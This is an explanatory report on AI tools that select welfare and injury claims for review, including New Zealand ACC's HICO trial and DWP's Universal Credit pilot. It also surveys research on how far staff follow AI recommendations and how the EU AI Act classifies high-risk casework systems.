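New Zealand's ACC pays weekly compensation to people who cannot work because of an injury. In October 2025 it began a trial of an AI tool called HICO ("Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes"), which picks out claims for staff to review. Bradley (2026) describes the trial in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, an article for the public broadcaster RNZ based on internal documents released under the Official Information Act. According to the documents, the tool is meant to find claims "that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors".

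HICO uses Claude Sonnet 3.5, a large language model made by Anthropic, to go through medical notes, correspondence with health providers, scans and transcripts of calls between clients and case managers. The trial covered people with bruises, sprains or strains who had received weekly compensation for 70 to 365 days, had undergone a high-tech scan in the previous six months and held a medical certificate saying they would still be unable to work. ACC left out complex claims, severe injuries and several other sensitive categories.

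The tool had to give each claim one of three labels: "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess". For each claim labelled "suspend", the system created an "Auto Alert" task for a case manager, who had to treat it as high priority and manually review the claim within 72 hours. The case manager could then refer the claim to a clinical advisor.

ACC tried three versions. The first flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, but human checks found that these flags were mostly false positives. The second flagged far fewer. ACC settled on a third, more "balanced" version, which flagged about half. A claimant could therefore be flagged by one version and not another, with no change in their injury or in the law. Selection depends heavily on settings that claimants never see, and ACC has withheld the prompts that instruct the model, to prevent "improper gain or improper advantage".

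When staff reviewed claims manually, clinical advisors recommended suspending entitlements in about 15% of them. With HICO, the figure was 23.5%.

ACC says HICO only flags claims, and people make every recommendation and decision. "Any recommendation for suspension is an action taken by a case manager," its deputy chief executive for technology and data, Michael Dreyer, told Bradley. He added that a review could also end with no action, or with more rehabilitation or financial support. Another deputy chief executive, Michael Frampton, told RNZ that ACC has always reviewed active claims and that HICO is a more efficient way to identify which ones to review (Walton, 2026, *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*).

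Bradley's account does not contradict ACC's on who decides. But "suspend" names an outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the description of HICO as a tool that only flags claims worth a second look. If the alert included that word, case managers knew the tool's result before they opened the file. Even without it, they would still have had a fair idea of the result from the urgent deadline and the purpose of the trial.

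#### Why more reviews led to a suspension recommendation

The rise from 15% to 23.5% could mean that HICO was good at finding claims that advisors would recommend suspending anyway. Suppose the two figures describe similar groups of people, and that advisors reviewing 100 claims would recommend suspending 15. HICO flags 50 of the 100. If it chose them at random, they would include seven or eight of the 15, and the suspension rate would stay at 15%. If they included all 15, the rate would be 30%. The reported 23.5% is about 12 out of 50, so HICO could have raised the rate by flagging 12 of the 15, without any change in how advisors judged claims.

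Suggestion could produce the same figure. Suppose HICO's flags were no better than chance, and advisors would normally have suspended only seven or eight of the 50 claims. If the alerts and the way staff framed their referrals led advisors to recommend suspending four or five more, the total would again be about 12. Both effects could also contribute, for example if HICO found ten of the 15 and suggestion added two.

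The published percentages are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Better targeting seems likely to explain at least part of the rise, since a modern language model can probably distinguish an ordinary sprain from a complicated one. ACC could measure how much by having advisors assess flagged claims without knowing that HICO had flagged them, then comparing their recommendations with those on similar claims that arrived in the usual way.

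Some of the rise may have nothing to do with the tool. RNZ (2026) reported that about 25,000 people had been on compensation for over a year, and that ACC's minister had told it to bring that number down. If the manual reviews took place before staff felt this pressure, the rate might have risen even without the tool.

There is some reason to take the effect of suggestion seriously, because ACC also supplied wording for the next step. ACC wanted case managers making a referral to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes that the two are unrelated. The pre-written question for the advisor was more open: did the clinical information support the view that the person's symptoms were due to the injury?

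Even the open question fits awkwardly with ACC's legal test. In an earlier response to an information request, ACC explains that it may suspend an entitlement under section 117 of the Accident Compensation Act if the need for it is no longer causally linked to the injury. The medical evidence must "clearly establish" this, and should preferably come from a clinician who has treated or assessed the person. Suppose a man's notes contain little about why his shoulder still hurts. An advisor could truthfully answer that the notes do not support a link with the original strain, but this gap in the evidence does not clearly establish that the strain is no longer the cause. An advisor who knows the test well would see the difference, but the form does not help them see it.

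The choice of labels may matter as much as the wording. Warren Forster, a lawyer and researcher who represents ACC clients, welcomes human involvement in the final decision but objects to what ACC chose to look for. News Wire's *ACC is using an AI tool to find injured New Zealanders* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, quotes him as saying that technology could help find missing diagnoses or treatment, but "ACC is effectively selecting people to exit". None of HICO's three trial labels meant "may need more help". A sprain that has not healed after months might be a sign of an injury that doctors missed, and the same notes could support either reading. A good reviewer could still spot the missed injury, and Frampton says that reviews check whether the diagnosis remains correct.

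#### What has happened since the rollout

HICO has been in full use since June 2026. It still screens only minor injuries, but now includes people who have received weekly compensation for 50 days or more, down from 70 in the trial. Bradley's report gives the number of claims flagged since then as 2,177 in one place and 2,117 in another, and Frampton later said 2,100. He said half of these reviews led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but he could not say how many of each. If the trial's rate of 23.5% still holds, about 500 of the reviews have led to a recommendation to suspend.

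ACC points out that this is a small number next to the 105,000 new weekly compensation claims it received in the past year. That may be the right comparison for the organisation's finances, but the share of similar claims that HICO flags matters more to someone off work with a sprained back. In the trial's final version, HICO flagged about half of such claims.

HICO also flagged too few claims to explain the rise in suspension letters that has drawn attention to it. ACC sent 17,310 of these letters in 2021, 26,305 in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came before the rollout in June. Even if ACC had suspended every claim HICO flagged, those suspensions would account for only about 3% of the 2026 letters. Frampton says ACC also sends the letter when someone becomes eligible for a state pension and, more recently, when a medical certificate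 expires, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people ACC has judged ineligible.

ACC will struggle to learn whether HICO's flags lead to the right decisions. RNZ (2025) reported that ACC does not systematically track what happens to people who leave the scheme. News Wire reported that 5,085 of the 11,262 long-term claims that ended in the year to June 2026 had no recorded reason for ending. Most of these claimants are not the people HICO screens, but the same gap in the records would affect both groups. If ACC wrongly suspends someone who is too ill or discouraged to challenge the decision, the tool will appear to have worked.

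Forster said most of the clients he had represented after recent suspensions got the decision overturned with medical evidence, though it could take months. This shows that some suspensions were wrong, and that a person can lose months of income before anyone corrects the record that ACC might learn from. It cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate, because people with a lawyer probably have stronger cases than average.

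### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

DWP is testing an AI model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, and says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These reviews check whether a claimant is getting the correct amount. They can reveal an overpayment, an underpayment or possible fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP had about 6,000 people working on these reviews by March 2025 and had reviewed 1.15 million claims, the National Audit Office reports.

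About six weeks before the news of the test, an MP asked DWP how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups such as older and disabled people. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures requested.

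That answer is compatible with the test, because a Targeted Case Review starts as a check on accuracy and a member of staff would decide whether to take it further. But if the review uncovers suspected fraud, the claimant faces an investigation partly because a model selected their claim. With the referral rate and the outcome rate for each group, anyone could have used the formula above to see whether a difference in adverse decisions came from who was selected or from what reviewers then decided.

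The formula leaves out the burden of the review itself, which can be heavy. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, who carried out the first empirical study of Targeted Case Reviews and interviewed 22 claimants for it, expect the scheme to reach millions of people (*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old disabled woman in Bristol whose Universal Credit claim was reviewed from August 2024 to July 2025. DWP was told that the distress had led her to attempt suicide. It began another review less than three months after the first ended, although its own rule is to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another in November. DWP has since told her that she will face no more.

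There is no sign that an AI model selected her, but a model could easily produce the same pattern. Her first review looked at rent from a lodger and the service charges on her flat, and circumstances like these often stay the same for years. If they raise a claimant's score, they will keep raising it after staff have checked them, unless the tool accounts for the earlier review.

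## How far staff follow AI recommendations

A ranking can determine whether a reviewer ever sees a file. Once the reviewer opens it, the outcome depends partly on how much weight they give the AI output. Researchers have found examples of staff approving whatever a tool suggests, catching its mistakes, and rejecting correct advice. Critics of AI in public services tend to assume the first will happen, while organisations that use it tend to assume the second. The results vary a good deal with the task, the time available and when staff see the output.

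### Four ways reliance can go wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the term "commission error" for acting on a wrong recommendation without taking account of the evidence against it. Suppose the housing agency's tool recommends an appointment, rather than a room tonight, for the woman whose landlord has locked her out. The reviewer makes a commission error if they have the doctor's letter about her insulin but accept the recommendation without taking the letter into account.

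An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the housing tool normally flags signs of domestic abuse, a reviewer who sees no flag may not look for them in the text messages. Commission and omission errors are both forms of automation bias. Omission errors are probably harder for an organisation to find, because the file contains no recommendation for anyone to question.

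Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. A reviewer who thinks young men can always find a sofa to sleep on might accept the recommendation "appointment" for a young man at once, but check the same recommendation carefully for a mother. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used the term in a 2023 paper on AI advice in the public sector. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper among several works on how people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe.

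Staff can also trust a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing it make a mistake. A reviewer who once caught the housing tool translating "locked out" as "moved out" might stop trusting its urgent flags, even though most of them are right.

Because of this, a human check can make results worse. As In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* points out, oversight sometimes introduces errors into outputs that were accurate or fair. When there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. Review then improves on the tool alone only if:

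(1 − a) × w > a × r

Here *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *w* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers override, and *r* is the share of right ones they override. If the tool is right 75% of the time, reviewers must override wrong recommendations at more than three times the rate of right ones to correct more errors than they introduce. The ratio must exceed nine if the tool is right 90% of the time, and 19 if it is right 95% of the time.

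This may help explain the results of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Where AI was better than people at a task, people working with AI typically did worse than the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone. On average, combining the two led to losses in decision tasks and gains in creating content.

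The formula weights all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally bad. Leaving someone without insulin is far worse than paying for a room they could have managed without. A housing reviewer who causes several unnecessary bookings for each dangerous refusal they prevent may still be doing a good job.

### What makes staff follow or reject an output

Workload is the best-known cause of automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found the same effect for mental load. This happens because accepting a recommendation takes seconds, while checking one may mean reading a dozen scanned documents, and a housing reviewer has five minutes.

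People also rely more on a system they believe is accurate, either because they have seen it do well or because someone has told them it does. This is sensible, but when a tool rarely makes errors, its reviewers have little reason to expect one. People rely less on a tool after watching it repeat the same mistake. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people also resist tools they cannot understand or influence, and giving them some control over the output reduces this resistance.

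Whether staff trust AI too much or too little may also depend on the kind of question it answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias, or relying too much on a system, in diagnostic tasks such as finding a fault in a cockpit or a disease in a patient, where the right answer can in principle be established. They have mostly discussed algorithm aversion, or relying too little on a system, in forecasting, where even a good prediction often turns out wrong. A case file involves both kinds of task. A reviewer may have to establish whether a woman has insulin in her flat and predict whether she will come to harm before next week. The same reviewer could therefore trust the AI summary too much and the urgency score too little.

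Experienced staff can compare an AI recommendation with their own judgement. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. The senior workers were also far more likely to send a case for investigation, even after the researchers accounted for the score and other features of the case. These findings don't show which group was right. But an office with high turnover will eventually have few staff who have done the job without the tool.

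Accountability can reduce or increase staff's reliance on AI recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who have to answer to others for their decisions show less automation bias. However, an organisation may ask for reasons only when staff depart from the tool's recommendation. If a reviewer overrides a warning and something terrible happens, the file shows the warning and their name beside the override, whereas a reviewer who follows a bad recommendation can say they relied on the tool. A reviewer who worries about this may accept advice they privately doubt.

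Loyalty to an employer can have a similar effect. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals from their experiment, none of whom expressed willingness to challenge their organisation's guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override AI recommendations.

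### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Researchers had found bias in language models used for hiring, but knew less about how that bias affected the people making the decisions, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people in the United States, recruited online. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview.

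Of the five candidates, two were White men, two were men of one other race (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one was plainly unqualified. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the work histories, and for each job kept the four that separate raters had scored most alike. Participants saw no AI advice for the first job. For the other three, a simulated AI favoured neither race, moderately favoured one, or recommended only candidates of one race. The moderate preferences came from tests of real language models, and some participants saw them reversed.

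Anyone who picks three people from two pairs ends up with more from one pair than the other, so the researchers could record which race each participant favoured. These are their estimates for high-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
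| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. The results for low-paid jobs were broadly similar. A low opinion of the AI did not reliably stop participants from following its recommendations. For high-paid jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones than when they had no AI. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the main result.

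The 90% figure comes from choices between candidates who were about equally good, so it can't be applied to AI recommendations in general. A participant who used the advice to break a tie ignored no evidence and did not pick a worse candidate. Participants also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each saw only four jobs, one of them without AI. The harm appears only when hundreds of choices are added up. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens in borderline cases, which are common in most offices that handle people's files, but it does not test well whether people can spot a bad recommendation.

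The participants were not professional recruiters, and some may not have been reading closely. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant chose the unqualified candidate.

#### Professionals who often ignored the advice

Gaudeul and colleagues, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

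About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

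Even when the AI's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by always following either AI, so they were largely rejecting useful advice.

The advice still changed whom professionals chose. Those deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led professionals to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

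People can override an AI tool almost half the time and still take on its bias, so a high override rate doesn't guarantee that the tool has little influence. Suppose reviewers choose between a man and a woman in 1,000 pairs, and without AI they pick the woman 520 times. A tool that always recommends the man leads them to switch from the woman to the man in 50 pairs. They now pick the woman 470 times, so they favour men overall while still overriding the tool in 47% of cases.

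The experiment provides less clear evidence of selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But they also found that these preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as without one. Someone who would have picked the German applicant anyway will agree with a tool that recommends the German. To show selective adherence, researchers need evidence that advice changes more decisions when it fits a stereotype than when it doesn't. Wilson and colleagues mostly did not find this in their experiment, where participants followed the AI about equally whichever race it favoured.

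### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues studied people who had more time to check. In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four hard questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a guess, questioned an AI model about the topic, and then answered again. The model answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

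The researchers measured confidence in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability a participant gives to an answer. On average, talking to the model raised the log odds of its answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. Participants could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still moved towards the model's mistakes. Their final accuracy was 71%, well above their first guesses but below the 75% they would have got by accepting all the model's answers. Seeing arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no clear gain overall.

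The other study is closer to office work. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. They rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after the research. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right for 75% of the questions. After the research, they were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This held even in a later wave of participants who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers.

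Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports an existing belief. An AI answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may become more confident in the conclusion even though the mistake is in a part they didn't check. For example, a housing reviewer might verify the woman's tenancy, her bank balance and the date the locks changed, and grow more confident in a recommendation that overlooks her insulin.

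Another possible explanation is that online sources are misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, so careful research would push anyone towards the wrong answer. Ten people did the same task without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%, about the same as the others, but that group is too small to show whether this explanation is right. The freelancers also mostly lacked expertise in these subjects, whereas caseworkers know the rules they apply. The AI models date from 2023 and make many more mistakes than current ones. Fewer AI mistakes lead to fewer wrong decisions, but may also give reviewers less practice at finding mistakes.

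### Risk scores in child welfare

Much of the research on real files concerns American child protection, where staff decide whether to investigate ("screen in") a report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk to the children. A technical fault made the system miscalculate some inputs, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch.

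Staff paid attention to the tool. Cases with a high enough risk of removal from home carried the label "mandatory screen-in", though staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Among cases that qualified for this label, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. The share of all cases investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

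Staff did not always follow the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried it, and 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake. The 57% is well above the overall investigation rate, so it may include some commission errors, in which staff followed a mistaken recommendation. But most of the miscalculations were small, and a family just below the threshold could still be at considerable risk.

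The evidence on scores that were too low is stronger. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. After investigating, the county accepted more than half of the cases scored too low for services, but only 15% of the others. So staff had noticed real problems that the displayed score understated.

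The staff were well placed to work around the data fault. They heard about the allegation directly and could check the original records, which still held the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study shows that experienced staff with good sources can work around this kind of fault. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a model that has learned a mistaken pattern, because the original records would not reveal the mistake.

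#### Scores that staff saw after discussing the case

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, to follow their reasoning. The teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment, for about 12 minutes each on average. For a randomly chosen subset, they also had a risk score from 1 to 20. The county told them to form an initial view before looking at the score, and then to take the score into account.

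Caseworkers had little use for mid-range scores. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless", since the team had to either investigate or not. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were likely to be removed from home within two years. This was under 5% for scores below 9, and 35% for a score of 20. The researchers saw nobody set a percentage above which they would normally investigate.

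Very high and very low scores got more attention. When such a score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. When a score disagreed, caseworkers usually explained why they thought the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or lacked information about the family's circumstances. Some of this criticism was fair, because the tool did not use the new report, but some caseworkers wrongly assumed that it counted parents' criminal records.

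The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had planned to take no further action but decided that someone should look into the case after seeing the scores, a 16 and a 20. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score". These few cases fit the idea that fear of blame pushes staff towards the more cautious option, which in child protection usually means investigating. At the housing agency, where managers watch the budget for emergency rooms, the same fear might make reviewers reluctant to override a "not urgent" label.

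Across all the reports, there was no significant link between the scores and the teams' decisions. Eiermann and colleagues did not measure whether the teams' judgement was better than the scores, so this result does not show that the teams were right to depart from them. The teams' explanations could have included both good reasons to reject bad scores and excuses for ignoring good ones. The recordings also come from one county when the tool was new, and caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

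#### A larger trial in which scores changed decisions

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Providing the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, so following the score more closely appears to have helped in this trial.

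The results from the two counties conflict less than they seem to. In both, staff responded mainly to the highest scores. Eiermann and colleagues also mention a larger trial in Douglas County, in which access to scores made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. An effect that small would be hard to detect in 207 discussions. The timing also differed. Northampton supervisors received the score with the records, whereas the Douglas County teams had already reached a view through discussion when they saw it.

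Studies of whole systems suggest that risk scores need not widen racial gaps. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the Allegheny tool reduced the differences between Black and White children in investigations and removals from home. Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider disparities in Northampton. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), a study of 121 counties, found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%, mostly among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. These studies measured the combined effect of staff and tools, so they don't show how often staff followed a score.

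#### Judges in Kentucky

Courts provide the clearest field example of selective adherence. A 2019 study by Albright, described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that the racial gap in incarceration in Kentucky grew after judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. Judges in counties with more White residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Those recommendations probably favoured release, in which case Black defendants benefited less from the same score.

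Reformers had hoped that risk scores would sharply reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial, but studies found a much smaller fall or none. De-Arteaga and colleagues put this down largely to judges differing widely in how far they complied. Judges may also treat mistakes differently depending on their direction. In Maryland, where human error had produced some faulty sentencing recommendations, judges were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences and tended to discount those that were too harsh.

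### Why the results differ

| Study | Who decided | What they saw, and when | How far they followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 online participants | Recommendations alongside résumés, for four minutes | Closely matched the AI's racial preferences |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | Grades for each pair of applicants | About 55% of the time |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 freelancers | An AI answer, then 20 minutes of research | Grew more confident in it, even when it was wrong |
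| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child welfare hotline staff | A score alongside the call and records | Investigated 66% of "mandatory" cases, and 57% of those mislabelled |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Teams of caseworkers | A score after an initial discussion | Changed two decisions |
| Baron and colleagues | Child welfare supervisors | A score alongside case records | Did more for the highest-risk children |

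In laboratory experiments, nobody loses a home if a participant chooses badly, and no manager asks about the decision later. The lack of such consequences cannot be the main reason for the differences in findings, because the two laboratory experiments on hiring produced almost opposite results. Expertise probably explains part of that contrast, as one experiment used online volunteers and the other used professionals.

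The tasks also differed, which may matter more. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes and saw candidates of equal quality, so they had little besides the recommendation on which to base a choice. Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score. Before choosing, they had also written down which characteristics mattered to them, and the researchers showed them a table of those answers. People seem harder to sway when they have their own reasons for a choice. The results from the Douglas County teams, which had discussed each case before seeing its score, also suggest this.

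The form of the output could also matter. Caseworkers ignored a score of 12 out of 20 because they were unsure what to do with it. A tool that writes "offer an appointment" gives a definite answer for every file, even when its confidence is low, and the reviewer cannot dismiss that answer as a neutral number.

Reliance can be called excessive only if someone knows the right answer. Recchia and colleagues had answers verified by experts, but in hiring there may be no such answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a person overseeing a hiring tool has to apply European discrimination law, which depends heavily on context and judges' assessment, and need not accept the developer's statistical measure of fairness. This makes it much harder to establish that automation bias unduly influenced the outcome. An auditor may be able to show that the tool changed a discretionary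 decision about a person's file, but not that it made the decision worse.

### Applying the findings to file review

None of these studies gives a percentage that an organisation can apply to its own staff. The housing agency would be wrong to assume that its reviewers will follow either 90% or 55% of recommendations. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) observe in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that evidence on how such tools affect real practice is still limited, even within child protection.

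The agency's reviewers have five minutes per file, many cases are borderline, and the recommendation is on the screen before they start reading. In these conditions they will probably follow the tool often, and a few minutes of extra checking may only make them more confident. Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the recommendation should make them more independent, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that people who have made up their minds may also dismiss a correct warning.

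The agency should be careful about applying the reassuring results from child welfare to its housing tool. The Allegheny and Douglas County tools calculated scores from administrative records, and Douglas County caseworkers often rejected a score because it took no account of the latest report. The housing tool processes the whole application and describes it in fluent sentences. Its reviewers therefore can't reject its output on the grounds that it had no access to the file, even when it has missed the most important page. Eiermann and colleagues say that AI that analyses such written material still needs to be studied.

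The reviewers in these studies also had the case in front of them. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct a score that was too low because they handled every call regardless of its score. The housing agency's reviewers can't correct a ranking that is too low if they never open the file.

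## Classifying the tool under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies a tool by the use its maker intends, not by how far staff follow its output, which varies from one office to another. The maker must classify the tool before selling it or putting it into service.

The Act's main duties for tools that affect people's cases apply to *high-risk* systems. Organisations may still use these systems, but the systems must work accurately and as intended, and someone must assess and reduce the risks to people's health, safety and rights. The duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the invented housing agency were in an EU country and bought its tool from a software company, the company would be the provider and the agency the deployer.

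Article 6 of the Act sets out the classification rules. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of them, with many worked examples, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow them, according to its briefing *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. A provider that disagrees with an example should therefore keep a record of its reasons.

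For tools that handle case files, the classification comes down to four questions:

1. Does Annex III of the Act list the intended use? If not, the tool is not high-risk on this ground.
2. Does one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) apply? If none does, the tool is high-risk.
3. Does the tool profile people? If so, it cannot use any of the exemptions.
4. Is the tool part of a larger system whose joint outputs influence the decision? If so, the provider has to classify the whole system.

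### Is the use on the list?

Annex III names eight areas, such as employment and migration, and lists particular uses within each. Four of these uses cover most decisions made from case files:

- point 4(a): recruiting or selecting people, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- point 5(a): assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits or services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
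- point 7(c): helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- point 8(a): helping courts to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts.

The housing agency's tool comes under point 5(a) because the European Commission counts housing support and social housing among essential services. The point covers public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, so it would also cover a contractor assessing applicants for the agency. It probably would not cover a charity choosing whom to admit to a shelter it runs on its own account.

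The high-risk category plainly includes tools that rank people. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that assesses social housing applicants' eligibility, urgency and priority from details such as income, age and household size. Another allocates limited hours of home care among people who already qualify. A third ranks applications for unemployment support when an authority cannot process them all at once, and the Commission calls it high-risk partly because it affects when people receive support.

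That matters for low-ranked files. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes material influence as an effect on the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome. The Commission's examples largely rule out the argument a provider could make in response, that a file's position in a queue affects only the timing of a decision. They also bring the legal test close to decision influence as defined earlier, which includes effects on timing.

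The Commission also classifies a tool that flags benefit applications for signs of fraud as high-risk, even if a case handler investigates the flagged applications, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal. New Zealand's HICO, which labels injury claims "suspend" for staff to review, would presumably be high-risk if an EU authority used it. A tool that only grants benefits is also high-risk.

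The Commission describes background-check software used in recruitment that labels applicants low, medium or high risk. An employer with many applicants may put the "high risk" ones last, or exclude them, before anyone reads their files. The Commission notes that human review is formally part of this process but the label heavily influences who advances.

Some tools used in the same offices fall outside the list. Software that only routes benefit applications to the team that should assess them is outside point 5(a), and a chatbot that helps asylum applicants find the right form is outside point 7(c). A job seeker's own CV-writing assistant is outside point 4(a), even if it helps them get an interview.

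#### General-purpose assistants

Many offices use general AI assistants not designed for casework. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents together establish an assistant's intended purpose. If they present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in one line of the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure shows a caseworker using the assistant to assess a claim.

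Deployers can also become responsible for the classification. Suppose the software company sells the housing agency a tool for transcribing meetings and clearly rules out other uses. If the agency sets it up to score applications for urgency, this change to the intended purpose makes the system high-risk. Under Article 25, the agency may then take on the provider's duties, which few housing offices are likely to be equipped to carry out.

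### Why adding a reviewer does not remove high-risk status

The European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, even if a person makes the final decision. This is because human involvement does not change the tool's purpose. For example, a tool that scores housing applications has the same purpose whether a reviewer reads every score or none.

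Having a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. If it did, a provider that complied with Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, would be exempt from all the other requirements for those systems.

Human involvement can matter for the exemptions, but only as evidence of how small the tool's task is. If a reviewer decides first and the tool then corrects the spelling, this order shows that the tool did not assess the case. If the tool produces an urgency score and a reviewer checks it afterwards, the tool has still assessed the application. The Commission specifically says that a provider cannot obtain an exemption just by adding a requirement for human involvement.

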